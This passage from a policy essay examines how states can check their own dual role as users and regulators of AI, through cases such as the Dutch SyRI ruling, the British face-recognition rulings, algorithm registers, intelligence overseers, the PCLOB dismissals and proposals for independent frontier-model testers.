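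Nobody has measured these rates for real regulators, and Sharkey and Vincent and colleagues offer reasoning rather than data on credibility. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In Robodebt, the department went ahead despite its own analysts' evidence against averaging, which suggests that knowledge is not enough. Britain's AI Security Institute has found faults in frontier models that the developers then acknowledged, which suggests that testers can gain expertise by testing models, without running them in a benefits office or a war. But the institute has also recruited from GCHQ, so some of its expertise may come from people who used such tools operationally.

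Regulators should also limit how far they rely on AI in their own work. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, warned that officials may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or tell whether it serves their interests, and that delegating to AI may undermine the legitimacy of governance. A developer whose model is blocked will want a reason that an official can explain and defend.

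These arguments support government use of AI, but they do not support exempting that use from the rules. An agency that has to document and test its own systems learns how burdensome the rules are and which of them catch real faults. An exempt agency learns only how AI works. If companies do have more confidence in a regulator with first-hand experience, experience of complying with the law should impress them most.

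### Are exemptions the price of having a law?

One argument for a narrow exemption for intelligence services is that it makes oversight more credible overall by allowing the rest of the law to pass. Governments rarely vote to let outsiders inspect their intelligence services, so a legislature that insists on such inspections may get no AI law at all. Nobody would then regulate companies or benefits agencies either.

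The history of the EU AI Act gives this argument some support. The European Commission excluded military systems from its first draft, before the governments began negotiating, which suggests that it thought covering them was unrealistic or beyond its powers. France, the main advocate of the broad national security exclusion, could not have blocked the Act alone, because the Council decides such laws by qualified majority. It would have needed at least three other governments, together representing with France more than 35% of the EU's population.

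The exclusion may have been necessary to pass the Act, but a government that asks for an exclusion in negotiations may still vote for the law without it. Nobody knows whether these governments would have rejected the Act over a narrower exclusion, such as one that left private suppliers covered or required an agency to show why a particular duty would harm national security. British data protection law includes the second requirement and applies it to the intelligence services. This shows that a narrower exclusion is possible, but not that the EU could have agreed on one, because a single national government with a majority in Parliament can pass such a law more easily than 27 governments can.

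The argument is also weaker for exemptions that governments add after a law is in force. Britain's data protection law already bound the police when Parliament widened their exemption in 2025, so the law did not depend on the wider exemption.

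## What can separate or check the two roles?

A state could end its dual role by no longer using AI or by handing regulation to a body outside government. Neither is likely, so the practical remedies give some power over one part of the state to another part or to an outsider.

### Regulators with power over state bodies

An independent regulator has its own governing law and staff. It can inspect a ministry, order it to stop using a system and sometimes fine it. This counters weak enforcement because the ministry no longer judges itself. Adams and colleagues counted independent oversight bodies for AI in only 28 of 135 countries, so data protection authorities do much of this oversight.

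In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had broken data protection rules in its use of Microsoft 365 office software. It ordered the Commission to stop some transfers of data outside Europe. The Commission changed its arrangements with Microsoft, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025. The AI Act gives the supervisor the job of enforcing the Act's rules on AI systems that EU institutions use.

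The supervisor had less success with Europol, the EU's police agency. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Within six months EU lawmakers amended Europol's rules to let it keep much of the data. Even when a regulator can make the state obey the law, lawmakers can still change the law to suit the state.

Britain is planning a regulator for police face recognition. In August 2026 the ICO, the data protection regulator, was still urging police forces to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). In November the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposed a single independent body to take over several existing oversight roles, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. It would cover other public bodies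 as well as the police.

William Webster, who holds one of those existing roles as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but thought it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which powers Parliament would put into law, who would decide whether a particular technology was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. The Dutch data protection authority's shortage of staff during the childcare benefits scandal showed how much funding matters.

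### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

Courts are independent of the agencies they judge and can strike down a law as well as enforce it. A well-known case about a government algorithm concerns System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the Dutch state used to look for benefit and tax fraud.

Agencies that wanted to investigate a neighbourhood asked the social affairs ministry to run a project. A separate body linked their files and replaced names with codes. The risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged cases that reached a fixed threshold. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate checked the flagged cases and issued risk reports, which could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the people concerned.

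Civil society groups sued, and on 5 February the Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation on SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fraud was costly and that fighting it could justify some intrusion. But the state had refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. It also could not tell whether the model discriminated, although the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

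The court also objected to how the state approved projects. Each agency decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the project as a whole. A group called the LSI gave only non-binding advice, and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat on the LSI, could take part in projects, and chose who would get a risk report. This arrangement fits medicine's definition of an institutional conflict of interest, and the court counted it against the law.

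The government did not appeal, according to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*. It had little to lose. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that municipalities had requested five projects and completed only two, and cites research by the newspaper De Volkskrant that SyRI had found no new fraud. (The court believed that all five had gone ahead.)

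The ruling was narrower than the headlines suggested. It left in force a general power for agencies to share data against fraud, and the judges declined to order the state to disclose its models. *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation by journalists at Lighthouse Reports, later reported that the LSI had continued to run similar projects in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods, some of them with the risk model from the childcare benefits scandal. Lawyers from the original case considered these projects a slightly adapted version of SyRI.

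Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024) recounts that the government announced a halt to these neighbourhood projects in November 2023, nearly four years after the judgment. It took journalists to find out whether officials were following the law as the court had settled it. By the time of the announcement, reporters had sent freedom of information requests to 21 municipalities. In Venlo, they found documents in which officials called ignoring privacy law a "political decision".

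A newer law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, lets four other partnerships share data, mainly to fight organised crime and money laundering. It took effect on 1 March 2025 (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024) and has some of the safeguards that SyRI lacked. People get a notice when the partners exchange their data, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. Only one partnership, which traces unexplained wealth, may run automated analysis, and the law provides for committees to advise on legality, according to the official gazette Staatscourant (2024). Even so, a trade union that had joined the case against SyRI opposed the law.

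### The British rulings on face recognition

South Wales Police used live face recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice in Cardiff, once in a shopping street and once at a defence trade exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, but he argued that the force had unlawfully processed an image of his face.

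He lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020. In the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), three of his five arguments succeeded:

- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- The force's data protection assessment was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life.
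- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not excuse the police force from checking the software for bias. An agency that buys AI still has this duty even if the supplier will not cooperate. The judges saw no clear evidence that the software was biased.

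Bridges lost his argument that the cameras were disproportionate. The judges thought the possible benefits were great and the effect on him minor. Police could therefore keep using the technology if they wrote better rules, and London's Metropolitan Police did so.

In February 2024, the London system confused Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the new rules but lost in April 2026. The High Court held in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) that the policy now set clear enough limits. Police could use the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or where they had intelligence that a wanted person would be present. A senior officer had to authorise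 each use.

The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or breached equality law, so the court did not decide either point. Page (2026) stressed in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* how much this narrow challenge left open. Big Brother Watch, the group that Carlo directs, asks for support for an appeal on its page *Facial recognition fight*.

*Bridges* required the police to write down their limits, but the police still drafted those limits themselves. A court can rule that an agency's rules are too vague, but it will rarely rule that the agency is the wrong body to write them.

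Bridges could sue because the police used the cameras openly, but someone whom an intelligence service has secretly profiled has no evidence to take to court.

### Public registers and impact assessments

Registers and impact assessments give claimants, journalists and regulators information to start from, which helps against both secrecy and weak enforcement. However, neither can stop the use of a system on its own.

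The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Publication was voluntary at first. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending, surveyed 70 central government organisations in 2024 and found 433 AI systems, of which only 5% (about 22) were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Some of the unregistered systems were experiments or harmless office tools, but without a risk assessment nobody could be sure which.

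Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they use software to make or support administrative decisions. The department answers questions about the system, and the answers determine which of four risk levels the system is assigned. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

The department fills in the form itself and has some room to adjust the result. If it claims at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the form takes 15% off its risk score. A system that scores 54% then drops from level III (51% to 75%) to level II (26% to 50%), where the software may decide cases without a person. The deduction is reasonable if the safeguards are real, but a department that wants full automation has a reason to overstate them.

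Publication has been patchy in Canada too. In 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, but departments had published fewer than 20 assessments by then. Many of the tools probably fell outside the rule, which excludes national security systems and software that plays no part in decisions about people. In November 2025, Canada added a wider register, with more than 400 systems.

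Academics rather than officials built Colombia's most detailed register of automated decision systems. A team at the University of the Andes searched public documents and listed 113 systems in 2023. Outsiders have no stake in hiding a system, but they can list only those they find. In 2025, Colombia's Constitutional Court strengthened outsiders' position by ruling that the state had wrongly refused a citizen the source code of CoronApp, the government's pandemic app.

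Even these three governments, which were willing to publish information, left gaps in it. Registers are most useful when someone else can check their accuracy, as the Dutch auditors did. They are least useful for defence and intelligence, which they normally leave out.

### Overseers with security clearance

Some countries let independent officials inspect secret work and publish what they safely can. This oversight is the main check on activities that AI and data laws exempt.

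In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, supervises surveillance by the police and intelligence services. A minister signs a warrant for the most intrusive methods, and a judge in the commissioner's office must then approve it. The commissioner's inspectors also check afterwards what the agencies did with the data.

In 2019 the commissioner concluded that MI5 had handled intercepted data unlawfully and that judges had approved warrants without knowing this. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal later confirmed serious failings dating back to 2014. Although the commissioner had the clearance and legal authority to see everything, he learned of the problem only when MI5 disclosed it, well after the agency had become aware of it. Australia's Ombudsman similarly relied on what departments told him about Robodebt.

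The warrants also regulate how agencies obtain and keep data more than what software they run on it. An agency that buys a frontier model to analyse files it already holds lawfully may not need a new warrant. The commissioner can inspect such work but does not certify that a model is safe, and his office would need different experts to do so.

The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. Before an operation begins, a commission called the TIB decides whether the minister's permission for it was lawful, and its decision is binding. The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) examines operations afterwards and handles complaints. It can also order the services to delete data, a power few intelligence overseers have. In June 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered them to delete five bulk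 datasets they had kept unlawfully.

A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 reduced the TIB's advance checks on some cyber operations against hostile states. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 over the plan. The government argued that an operation against hackers changes too quickly for a detailed permit. In exchange for the reduced checks, the law let the CTIVD halt such operations while they were under way. Oversight during an operation may suit frontier AI, since an agency can replace a model several times in one operation, but the CTIVD needs enough technical staff to keep up.

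### The American privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews US counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. It has five seats and access to classified material, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. Its influence comes from its reports, so it needs readers to believe they are independent.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving the board with one member. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in May that their dismissals were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

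The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged judges to protect the privacy board.

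LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. It has kept publishing with only one. In April 2026 it released a report supporting Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The remaining member, Beth Williams, had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, told people not to "fall for it". A spokesperson replied that these were professional staff reports, issued under rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had enough members (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)).

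The report may be sound, but readers who might have trusted the same conclusion from a bipartisan board now have less reason to, and the board cannot fix that by writing better reports. Europeans also have a stake, because the board has a role in the safeguards for personal data that companies send from the EU to the United States, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

### Legislators and inspectors general

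A legislature can remove an exemption, which no regulator or inspector can do. Its committees can also question officials in private and refuse money for a programme.

The executive often controls what committees can see and publish. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sends its reports to the prime minister, who can require it to leave out sensitive material. Its report on Russian interference reached Boris Johnson in October 2019 but did not come out until July 2020, after a general election. In 2025 the committee complained that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, a department it helps oversee.

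American inspectors general work inside a department but report to both its head and Congress, and they can audit secret programmes. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found that military units and contractors working on AI did not consistently protect their data, a fault outsiders could hardly have discovered. The defence secretary can stop such an audit on national security grounds, but must then explain why to Congress.

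Inspectors general are also easy to remove. Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

### Outside assessors for classified tests

For frontier models, the most specific American proposal is Mingyan Liu's answer to the NSA director's double role in setting and applying the classified standard. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu suggested adding assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit laboratories and institutes that work for the government under long-term agreements. She named four candidates:

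- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory; and
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The Defense Department would choose the assessors, who would stand between the developer and the agencies. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu compared this with FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. She argued that they have no stake in the result, since their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for funding.

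That makes them independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which would therefore be checking its own sponsor. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsors Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the dispute with Anthropic, runs that office.

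Federal purchasing rules require these centres to act objectively and avoid organisational conflicts of interest. Their agreements can last five years, which protects them better than a one-year contract would, but the sponsor decides whether to renew. In 2019 the same Pentagon office ended its contract for JASON, a group of academic scientists who advised the government through MITRE, and the nuclear weapons agency had to intervene to keep the group going.

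The proposal would therefore work best against honest mistakes. A second team could catch a badly designed test or a scoring error. The proposal would do less about an NSA director who wanted a low threshold to get early access to more models, because the centre would advise on the measurement and the agencies would still make the decision.

A civilian sponsor for the assessors would help separate the two roles. NIST, a civilian agency, already sponsors a cybersecurity research centre, though MITRE runs that one too. Congress could also require the assessors to send their findings to its intelligence committees, and require the NSA director to explain in writing any decision to overrule them. The safety board for US nuclear weapons sites works in a similar way. The extra step would have to fit within the review's 30-day limit.

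### Tests shared between countries

A foreign tester does not answer to the same president or minister as the agencies that use the AI. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI and published their findings. That November, nine countries and the EU also formed a network of testing bodies, and they have run joint exercises since.

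If two testers each miss one dangerous model in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But if they use the same questions and methods, they will tend to miss the same models, and the share missed by both could stay close to one in five. Shared testing therefore helps most when each country designs some of its own tests.

It can also make suppression harder, since an American official who stops an American report has no authority over a British report. However, a partner that publishes against an ally's wishes may lose access to the next model. Close allies also want many of the same capabilities. Britain's institute has links to GCHQ, which works closely with the NSA, so both governments could prefer to keep a useful model in service.

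### A tester with its own statute

No statute set out the duties of the US testing centre when officials told it to stop publishing in June 2026. A law could give a testing body a director with a fixed term, its own budget and a duty to publish, but the bills so far offer less.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit to government testing before deployment and would fine those that did not comply at least $1 million a day, which would give the tester power over companies. But the bill puts the programme in the Energy Department, which builds nuclear weapons, has its own uses for AI, and answers to the president. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

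In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said legislation would make the AI Security Institute a body at arm's length from ministers. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to do this. The planned Police Reform Bill may create an independent body sooner, but for police biometrics rather than frontier models.

Even a good statute would leave an American tester vulnerable to dismissals and vacancies. The privacy board and the nuclear weapons safety board both have statutes, yet dismissals or unfilled vacancies left each with a single member. How far Congress can protect a director from dismissal depends on the courts, so the privacy board's case matters beyond surveillance law. Congress could still protect the work in other ways, such as requiring the tester's staff to send each result to congressional committees even when the tester has no director.

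The table matches these checks to the five forms of the conflict.

| Form of the conflict | Checks that help most | What they can do | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for the state | Cleared overseers, legislators | Inspect exempt work, or narrow the exemption | The agency withholds facts, or lawmakers widen the exemption |
| Weak enforcement against state bodies | Independent regulators, courts, public registers | Order changes, strike down rules, and bring systems to light | Too few staff, long delays and missing entries |
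| Leniency toward a supplier the state needs | Outside assessors, foreign testers | Produce a second result that officials must explain away | A shared sponsor or shared interests, and no power to block a model |
| Secrecy about tests | A tester with a legal duty to publish, joint testing, inspectors general | Get findings to the public or to Congress | Classification, dismissals and empty seats |
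| Regulatory power used to bargain over a purchase | Courts, and laws that keep buyers out of security findings | Examine motives and require notice and reasons | Judges defer to the executive on national security |
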